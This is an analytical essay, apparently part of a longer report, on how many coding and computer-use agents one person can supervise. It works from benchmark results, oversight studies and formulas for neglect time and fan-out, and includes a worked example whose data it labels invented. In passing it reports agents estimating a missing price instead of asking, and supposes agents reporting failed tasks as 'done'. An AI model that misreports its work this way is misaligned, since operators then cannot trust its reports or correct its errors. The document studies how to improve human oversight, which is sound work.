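In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* put time horizons for visual computer use at one or two minutes, 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Inaccurate mouse clicks were one suspected cause, since they accounted for 75% of the failures examined in the original OSWorld study. By 2026, agents tested on *OSWorld 2.0* handled individual clicks and commands well, and failed mainly because they lost track of instructions, missed new messages and guessed when they should have asked.

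When METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it assumed that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On that assumption, and with every task treated as 1.6 hours long, the two results for Opus 5 give rough 50% horizons of 39 and 74 minutes. Computer-use horizons have therefore grown about as fast as software horizons, or somewhat faster. Software horizons rose from about an hour to 27 hours and are still 22 to 42 times as long. The true gap may be smaller, because the 27-hour figure comes from newer models and *OSWorld 2.0* gives no credit for a nearly finished task.

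The time a person needs for a task also predicts its difficulty for agents less well here than it does for software. Of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Steps a person does without thinking, such as closing a moving pop-up, can be hard for an agent. Length still matters, since the mid-2026 models in the paper's comparison completed none of the tasks longer than 163 minutes.

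Runs on these tasks are long enough for an operator to do other work. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026, simulated runs on the offline part of the benchmark took about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 6-minute interactions, fan-out would be 7.7 for Astra and 13.5 for Sol. Sol's fan-out is higher only because its runs take longer, and its partial score is lower (65.7% against 72.6%).

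### When the agent stops for a person

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent systems and found requests for confirmation "exceedingly rare". Some systems paused, but only when they could not continue, for example without a password or card details. The paper gives no rate per task or per hour, so operators have to count confirmations in their own logs.

When an agent stops so the operator can log in, the pause can protect the operator by accident, because it comes just before a purchase. An operator who logs in beforehand and saves a card number lets the agent run for longer but removes that pause.

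Zhou and colleagues also built a model that places confirmations where they minimize the expected total time, including the time to find an error and redo the work after it. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model spaces checks according to how much work an error would waste, which suits reversible steps. An irreversible step such as a payment needs a check even if it comes early in the run, when an error would waste little work.

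*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope, and using drafts, dry runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows. Asking before every step would be safer only if people read what they approve. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), some regular users of AI described approving commands without examining them.

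Newer agents seem to separate the two kinds of decision better. According to OpenAI, Astra can ask a question in its coding tool and keep doing work that does not depend on the answer, but it waits for the answer when the decision is consequential. On OpenAI's computer-use safety benchmark, built from tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5.

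### Escalating to a stronger model

An agent that is struggling can also hand its task to another model. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, had a small model start each task on the original OSWorld and pass it to Claude Opus 5 if the small model seemed likely to fail. They estimated this risk by measuring whether the small model's internal activity looked more like its activity during past failures or past successes.

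One small model succeeded on 37.4% of tasks alone and 73.7% with this system, which handed over 64% of the tasks. Opus 5 scored 72.9% when it did every task itself, and cost about a quarter more. Handing over the same share of tasks at random gave 61.7%, so the warning signal was useful, but it was still weak. The paper reports the signal's accuracy during a run for two models. It ranked a failing step as riskier than a successful one only 58% of the time for one model and 61% for the other, where guessing would give 50%.

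A signal of this quality is accurate enough for deciding when to call a second model, but not for deciding when to interrupt a busy person. Across four small models, the system handed 43% to 64% of tasks to Opus 5, so an operator in its place would have received about half of them. If a stronger model receives these tasks first, the operator only has to handle the stops that require a person, such as when the agent needs a password or permission to pay.

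### How well people check a session

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to check a finished session. Twelve people used a browser agent's screenshots and written steps to judge whether it had answered questions correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. With an ordinary display, people took an average of 233 seconds per session and judged 73% correctly. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they took 221 seconds and judged 77% correctly. A timer turned red after five minutes, so unhurried checks might take longer.

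The accuracy figures overstate how well participants found errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The new display improved accuracy only by stopping them from rejecting two correct answers. When they missed an error, it also raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

If one session in five is wrong, a 4-minute check that finds 54% of errors saves the operator time on average only when a missed error would waste more than 4/(0.2 × 0.54) = 37 minutes.

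People also miss errors while the agent is running. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people supervised three browser tasks at once. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family, and 10 of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. In another task, the shopping cart held two items but the log showed three, and the participant believed the log.

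In an experiment with a coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues found that 36 participants readily identified faulty work when a check failed, but often missed silent defects while feeling confident. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents in which the strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them. Together these results favor preventing harmful actions over relying on people to notice them.

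### Two tasks with the same run length

Suppose two agents each run for 40 minutes. One repairs a test suite in its own copy of the code. The other books a trip. It pays for a non-refundable flight at minute 12 and can cancel everything else free of charge. Each agent has a 0.5% chance per minute of making a mistake, and nothing alerts the operator when it does. The wrong flight would cost the same as 480 minutes of work. The operator will accept a loss of 10 minutes.

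In either task, a wrong turn before minute 30 wastes more than 10 minutes, so it ends the neglect time under the working definition. Wrong turns are equally likely in both tasks, and both have an average neglect time of about 36 minutes. With 6-minute interactions, the formula gives a fan-out of 7 for each.

An unattended test-suite run wastes only about 4 minutes on average, because the operator can discard the copy. An unattended flight booking wastes the same 4 minutes, but it also has a 6% chance of buying the wrong flight, which adds 28 minutes to the expected loss.

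Separate neglect times show the difference. Let λ be the chance of a wrong turn per minute and L the expected loss that the operator accepts. After t minutes without a check, the chance of a wrong turn is about λt, and on average it has wasted half of that time. For reversible work the expected loss is therefore λt²/2, and setting this equal to L gives

t = √(2L/λ) = √(20/0.005) = 63 minutes

An irreversible step that comes t minutes after the last check also has a chance of about λt of resting on a wrong turn, but then the full damage D follows at once. Setting λ × t × D equal to L gives

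t = L/(λD) = 10/(0.005 × 480) = 4.2 minutes

The operator can leave the test suite alone for the whole run, but needs to check the flight booking in the 4 minutes before the agent pays. Returning at minute 36, the average for the two tasks, would be needlessly early for the test suite and 24 minutes too late for the booking.

The second formula also shows which irreversible steps need confirmation:

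| Irreversible step | Cost if wrong | Longest acceptable time since the last check |
|---|---|---|
| Email asking a hotel about parking | 10 min | 200 min |
| Flight with a change fee | 60 min | 33 min |
| Non-refundable flight | 480 min | 4 min |

If the agent stops and asks before paying, the operator no longer has to check on it at the right moment. A late answer then delays the booking instead of wasting money on a ticket. The fare may rise while the agent waits, so it helps to approve a maximum price. The booking needs two interactions instead of one. Its neglect time averages 20 minutes, and fan-out is 20/6 + 1 = 4.3, compared with 7.7 for test-suite runs that last the full 40 minutes.

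Confirmation alone may not be enough. If the operator catches 54% of errors, as people did when checking finished sessions, the expected loss from the flight falls from 28 minutes to 13, which is still above the limit. People may catch more errors when checking a date and a price on a payment page than when checking a whole session. Booking a flight with a change fee worth 60 minutes reduces the expected loss to 3.5 minutes, even if nobody checks the booking.

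## A worked estimate for one operator and several coding agents

The test-suite repair and the flight booking had the same average neglect time but needed different supervision, so an estimate of team size should cover one class of task at a time.

### Collecting the data

1. Choose a class of task and write down an acceptance standard. The class might be bugs in one service that would take a skilled person about two hours. The standard might be that the fix passes tests the operator wrote beforehand and that the operator would merge it unedited.
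2. Log when each agent starts and stops, and why it stopped. Many agents can run a script, called a hook, when their status changes. The signals differ between products, as forketyfork (2026), in *Running 9 AI Coding Agents at Once*, found. Claude Code sends one signal when it finishes and another about ten seconds later if nobody reacts, so a careless script would log two stops. Gemini's agent sends one after every step, which would make its runs look far too short.
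3. Log every minute of attention, including reading. METR's *Coding Agent Transcript Analysis Pipeline*, a set of free programs, gives a rough substitute by counting the ten-minute windows described earlier and dividing each one among the sessions the person typed in.
4. Audit a random sample of "done" reports, picking them before looking at the work. If an audit finds a failure, record when the agent took its first costly step.
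5. Estimate neglect time and interaction time as distributions, add resumption and auditing, and calculate fan-out and the expected output for several team sizes.
6. Test the prediction by changing the number of agents. Choosing each day's number at random keeps a new model or an easy week from favoring one team size.

### From six agents to four

All the data in this example are invented. An operator logs 100 bug fixes, each of which takes one run and one interaction. The interaction times in the table cover instructing, answering and reviewing.

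| Neglect time | Runs | Interaction time | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 21 | 2 min | 35 |
| 15 min | 31 | 5 min | 39 |
| 30 min | 25 | 10 min | 21 |
| 60 min | 18 | 25 min | 5 |
| 120 min | 5 | | |

Neglect tolerance averages 30 minutes and interaction time averages 6 minutes, so the fan-out is 30/6 + 1 = 6. The medians, 15 and 5 minutes, would give 4, but averages are the right input because a few long runs account for much of the working time.

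The operator also needs 2 minutes per visit to recall the task, and spends 20 minutes auditing one task in ten, which averages 2 minutes per task. Interaction time is now 10 minutes, so

FO = 30/10 + 1 = 4

This figure is uncertain even if the operator timed everything perfectly. The 95% confidence interval is about 3.4 to 4.7 with 100 independent runs that vary this much, and would be 2.9 to 5.6 with 25.

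At 10 minutes per task, the operator can finish at most 6 tasks an hour. Agents stop at random, however, so the machine-repair formula predicts 4.8 tasks an hour with four agents and 5.7 with six. The two extra agents add 0.9 tasks an hour and lengthen the average wait at each stop from 10 minutes to 23. (The interaction times here vary a little less than the formula assumes, so the real waits should be slightly shorter.)

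### Comparing the prediction with a trial

Suppose the operator tries six agents and finishes only 4.9 tasks an hour instead of 5.7. The operator can check the log for longer interactions. If they now take 12 minutes because the operator has more to recall on each visit, the formula predicts this output, with the operator busy 97% of the time and six agents hardly better than four.

If interactions still take 10 minutes but the operator takes another 10 minutes to notice each stop, the formula predicts 5.3 tasks an hour, with the operator busy only 88% of the time. Better alerts would help in this case but not in the first. If neither explanation fits, the agents may be stopping at the same time or damaging one another's work.

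### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from the base case of four agents. In the last row, the operator misses an error in 12% of finished tasks and has to repair it later.

| Input | Range | Fan-out | Most tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 25 to 35 min | 3.5 to 4.5 | 6 throughout |
| Instructing, answering and reviewing | 5 to 7 min | 4.3 to 3.7 | 6.7 to 5.5 |
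| Resumption cost | 0 to 6 min | 4.75 to 3.1 | 7.5 to 4.3 |
| Share of tasks audited | none to one in four | 4.75 to 3.3 | 7.5 to 4.6 |
| Operator's time to repair each missed error | 0 to 2 hours | 4 to 2.2 | 6 to 2.5 |

Repairs change the estimate most and are also the easiest input to leave out. Neglect time does not change the hourly limit, although benchmarks and product announcements emphasize it. Near the base case, cutting interaction time by a minute raises fan-out about three times as much as adding a minute of neglect time.

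### Adding one shared failure

Suppose the operator adds a wrong line to the instructions that all four agents read. Every task then fails the acceptance standard, but the agents still report each one as done. With one task in ten audited at random, an audit reveals the problem after an average of ten finished tasks, or about two hours. By then, four more tasks are in progress.

If the operator recognizes the shared cause at once, diagnosis takes 20 minutes and each of the 14 tasks takes 3 minutes to correct and restart, for a total of 62 minutes. This day produces about 20 good tasks, compared with 38 finished tasks in a normal eight-hour day.

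If this happens one working day in 20, it lowers average output by about 2.5%, which barely changes the best team size. But on such a day, a team that promised 38 fixes by evening would fall short by almost half. The estimate should therefore include the output on a bad day separately from the average.

Auditing the first task after every change to the shared instructions would limit the damage to about five tasks. Each audit takes 20 minutes, in which the team would otherwise finish 1.6 tasks. With these numbers, the audits are worthwhile if more than about one change in seven contains such a mistake.

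### Three targets, three team sizes

The estimate so far measures success only by finished tasks, but an operator may care more about keeping agents busy, producing work that meets the standard, or keeping the total cost down. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) cites management research showing that the best number of subordinates depends on the goal and on how much reliability matters relative to cost. The best number of agents depends on the same factors if errors become more common as the team grows.

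Suppose the share of finished tasks with a missed error grows by 3 percentage points for each agent in the team, so it is 12% with four agents and 18% with six. Suppose also that each missed error later takes someone an hour to repair. The last column is the operator's whole hour divided by the number of finished tasks, plus the average repair time per task.

| Agents | Running on average | Finished per hour | Sound when finished, per hour | Minutes of people's time per task |
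|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 20.2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 21.4 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 22.8 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 24.5 |

As the operator adds agents, the number at work rises toward a limit of three, and with eight agents it is within 1% of that limit. The output of sound work is highest with six agents, and the cost per task is lowest with four. Going from four agents to six adds about one sound task and about one missed error every two hours.

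The cost column includes the operator's idle minutes. An operator who can use those minutes for other work would want fewer than four agents.

These differences depend on the rising error rate. If it stayed at 12% for every team size, each extra agent would improve all the columns and the three targets would give the same answer. Some evidence suggests that reviewers become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell. Some of the extra approvals may have been justified, and the study did not vary the number of agents per person, so the 3% figure remains a guess.

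This is also the hardest input to measure. Telling 12% from 18% reliably takes about 550 audits at each team size. At one audit per ten tasks, the operator in this example would need roughly six months to collect them at each size. Operators with similar tasks can pool their audits, but someone working alone probably cannot show that six agents are worse than four, and has to decide how much risk to accept.

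Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents*, a course page for Claude Code users, offers a practical substitute. It recommends starting with two or three sessions and adding more only while the operator can keep up with reviewing their work. It also suggests considering the number of merged changes together with the rate of rework. Rework is quicker to count than audited errors, but it misses errors nobody has found yet.

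### How many agents people manage

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives the closest published figures to an average number of agents at work. It covers seven staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026. While at least one session was active, the heaviest user averaged 2.32 working main agents, and the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. On the same measure, the operator in the example would average 2.1 with three agents and 2.5 with four.

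METR's measure somewhat overstates how much the agents work. It leaves out the time when nothing is running, so it cannot fall below 1, whereas a single agent in the example works only 75% of the time. METR's code also treats a session as active through any gap of less than ten minutes, so an agent that waits nine minutes for an answer counts as working throughout.

The heaviest user also had the largest estimated time saving. A language model estimated that this person's tasks would have taken 11.6 times as long without AI, compared with 2.1 times for the person who ran the fewest agents at once. METR treats such figures as soft upper bounds on the real gain, partly because people use agents for low-value jobs they would otherwise skip. METR also cannot tell whether running more agents caused the saving. The heaviest user wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which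 sometimes let agents run for one to three hours. This could explain both the number of agents and the time saved.

Most people run far fewer agents than enthusiasts do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a week of OpenAI Codex use in June. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once for more than 30 seconds, and most of the rest peaked at two. Many may have had only one job to delegate, so these figures don't show how many agents they could manage.

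Interviews and practitioners' accounts give higher numbers, but these usually count sessions rather than working agents. The 14 experienced developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* had at some point run between three and eight sessions at once, and one of them had used 20 in the cloud for small, isolated jobs. Participants in the later experiment expected to be able to supervise 2.6 agents comfortably with ordinary tools and 4.0 with the dashboard. The experiment's tasks included no code review, so both expectations may be too high for real work.

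Among individual programmers, Peter Steinberger reported running three to eight agents, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), and forketyfork ran nine. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) describes running several agents, although he can review and merge only one significant change at a time. He gives the other agents research questions and small maintenance jobs, which take little attention. Because his agents work on different classes of task, their number does not show how many significant changes one person can supervise.

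Others have settled on fewer. Armin Ronacher, creator of the web framework Flask, told Gergely in *New trend* that he runs parallel agents less than he used to because he can review only so much. In LeadDev's *The rise of coding with parallel agents* (2025), a software company's technology chief put the limit at "a couple of parallel sessions". Both accounts date from 2025, and agents can now run for longer, but longer runs do not remove the limit that both people describe.

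Companies that sell tools for running agents report more agents per person, and they have a commercial incentive to do so. Superset's *managing coding agents in parallel* reports five to seven agents per person, with a goal of 100. It also reports that most of the company's agents spend more time waiting for review than working. If that holds on average, at most about three of six agents are working at any moment, compared with 2.8 in the example.

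### Why open sessions are not fan-out

An open session may be working, waiting for the operator or forgotten. METR's heaviest user often had ten or more terminals open, over four times that person's average number of working agents. Peak counts are also misleading. In Johnston and colleagues' data, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff peaked at five or more agents during the week, but the median employee's agents ran for only 2.5 hours a day combined.

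Subagents can raise the count much further. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, ran five sessions in a terminal and another five to ten in a browser, according to Slashdot's *Creator of Claude Code Reveals His Workflow*. Months later, in dev.ua's *Creator Claude Code revealed that his workflow includes thousands of AI sub-agents*, he still reported five to ten sessions but said a few thousand agents worked every night. In June, he spoke of managing a few hundred agents that morning and tens of thousands on some days. *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (Goldman, 2026) explains that another Claude now writes the prompts.

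For the fan-out formula, a session with 500 subagents is therefore one agent with a larger output to review.

Suppose the operator in the example has six sessions open, and each main agent keeps three subagents running while it works. The same afternoon could produce any of these figures:

| What the operator counts | Agents |
|---|---|
| Peak, including subagents | 24 |
| Average at work, including subagents | 11.4 |
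| Open sessions | 6 |
| Average main agents at work | 2.8 |

Only the last figure is comparable to the formula's prediction. If six agents stopped at perfectly spaced times, an average of three would be working.

Adding subagents does not reliably increase the amount of finished work either. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared 2,124 runs of three coding agents with and without parallel subagents. Allowing subagents increased how much text the models processed, but the effect on success varied with the tool and the task. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), clearing a single agent's conversation and letting it continue from the existing code gave about the same benefit as subagents at equal cost. An operator could therefore get the same result whether the session counts as one agent or several.
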